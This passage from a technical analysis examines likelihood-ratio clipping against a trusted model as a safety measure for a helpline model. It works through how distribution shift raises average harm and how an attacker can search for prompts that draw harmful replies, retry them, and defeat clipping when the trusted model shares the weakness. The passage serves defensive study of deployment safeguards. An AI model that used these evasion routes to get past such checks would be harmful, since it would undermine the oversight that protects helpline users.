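The average also depends on who sends messages. Suppose 1% of messages are of a kind the model handles badly, with an expected harm of 0.8, and the rest have an expected harm of 0.02. The average is 0.028. If that kind grows to 4% of messages, the average passes 0.05, even though the model hasn't changed. This could happen without ill intent, for example if a new filing rule prompts a wave of questions.

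Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common after training, or users may rephrase requests to evade detection. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for changes and recalibrating when they occur. Both steps take time, and the helpline's users bear the harm until recalibration is finished.

If one message in 10,000 gets a fully harmful reply, those failures add only 0.0001 to the average harm. But a user who wants a harmful answer can search for such a message, send it every time, and post it online for others. For that user, what matters is the most harmful reply he can find a way to get, which neither theorem limits.

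Clipping itself offers some protection here because it applies to every message. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that makes the new model give a harmful reply 99% of the time and refuse 1% of the time. The trusted model gives that harmful reply once in a million times and otherwise sends the same refusal. With $\beta=2$, the clipped policy gives the harmful reply about once in 5,000 times. The software would need about 100 drafts for each reply it sent. An attacker who tried 5,000 times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

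This protection depends on the trusted model resisting the same attack. Developers will often train the new model from the trusted one, so a prompt that draws a harmful reply from the new model may well draw it from both. The likelihood ratio for that reply is then close to 1, and clipping does not block it.
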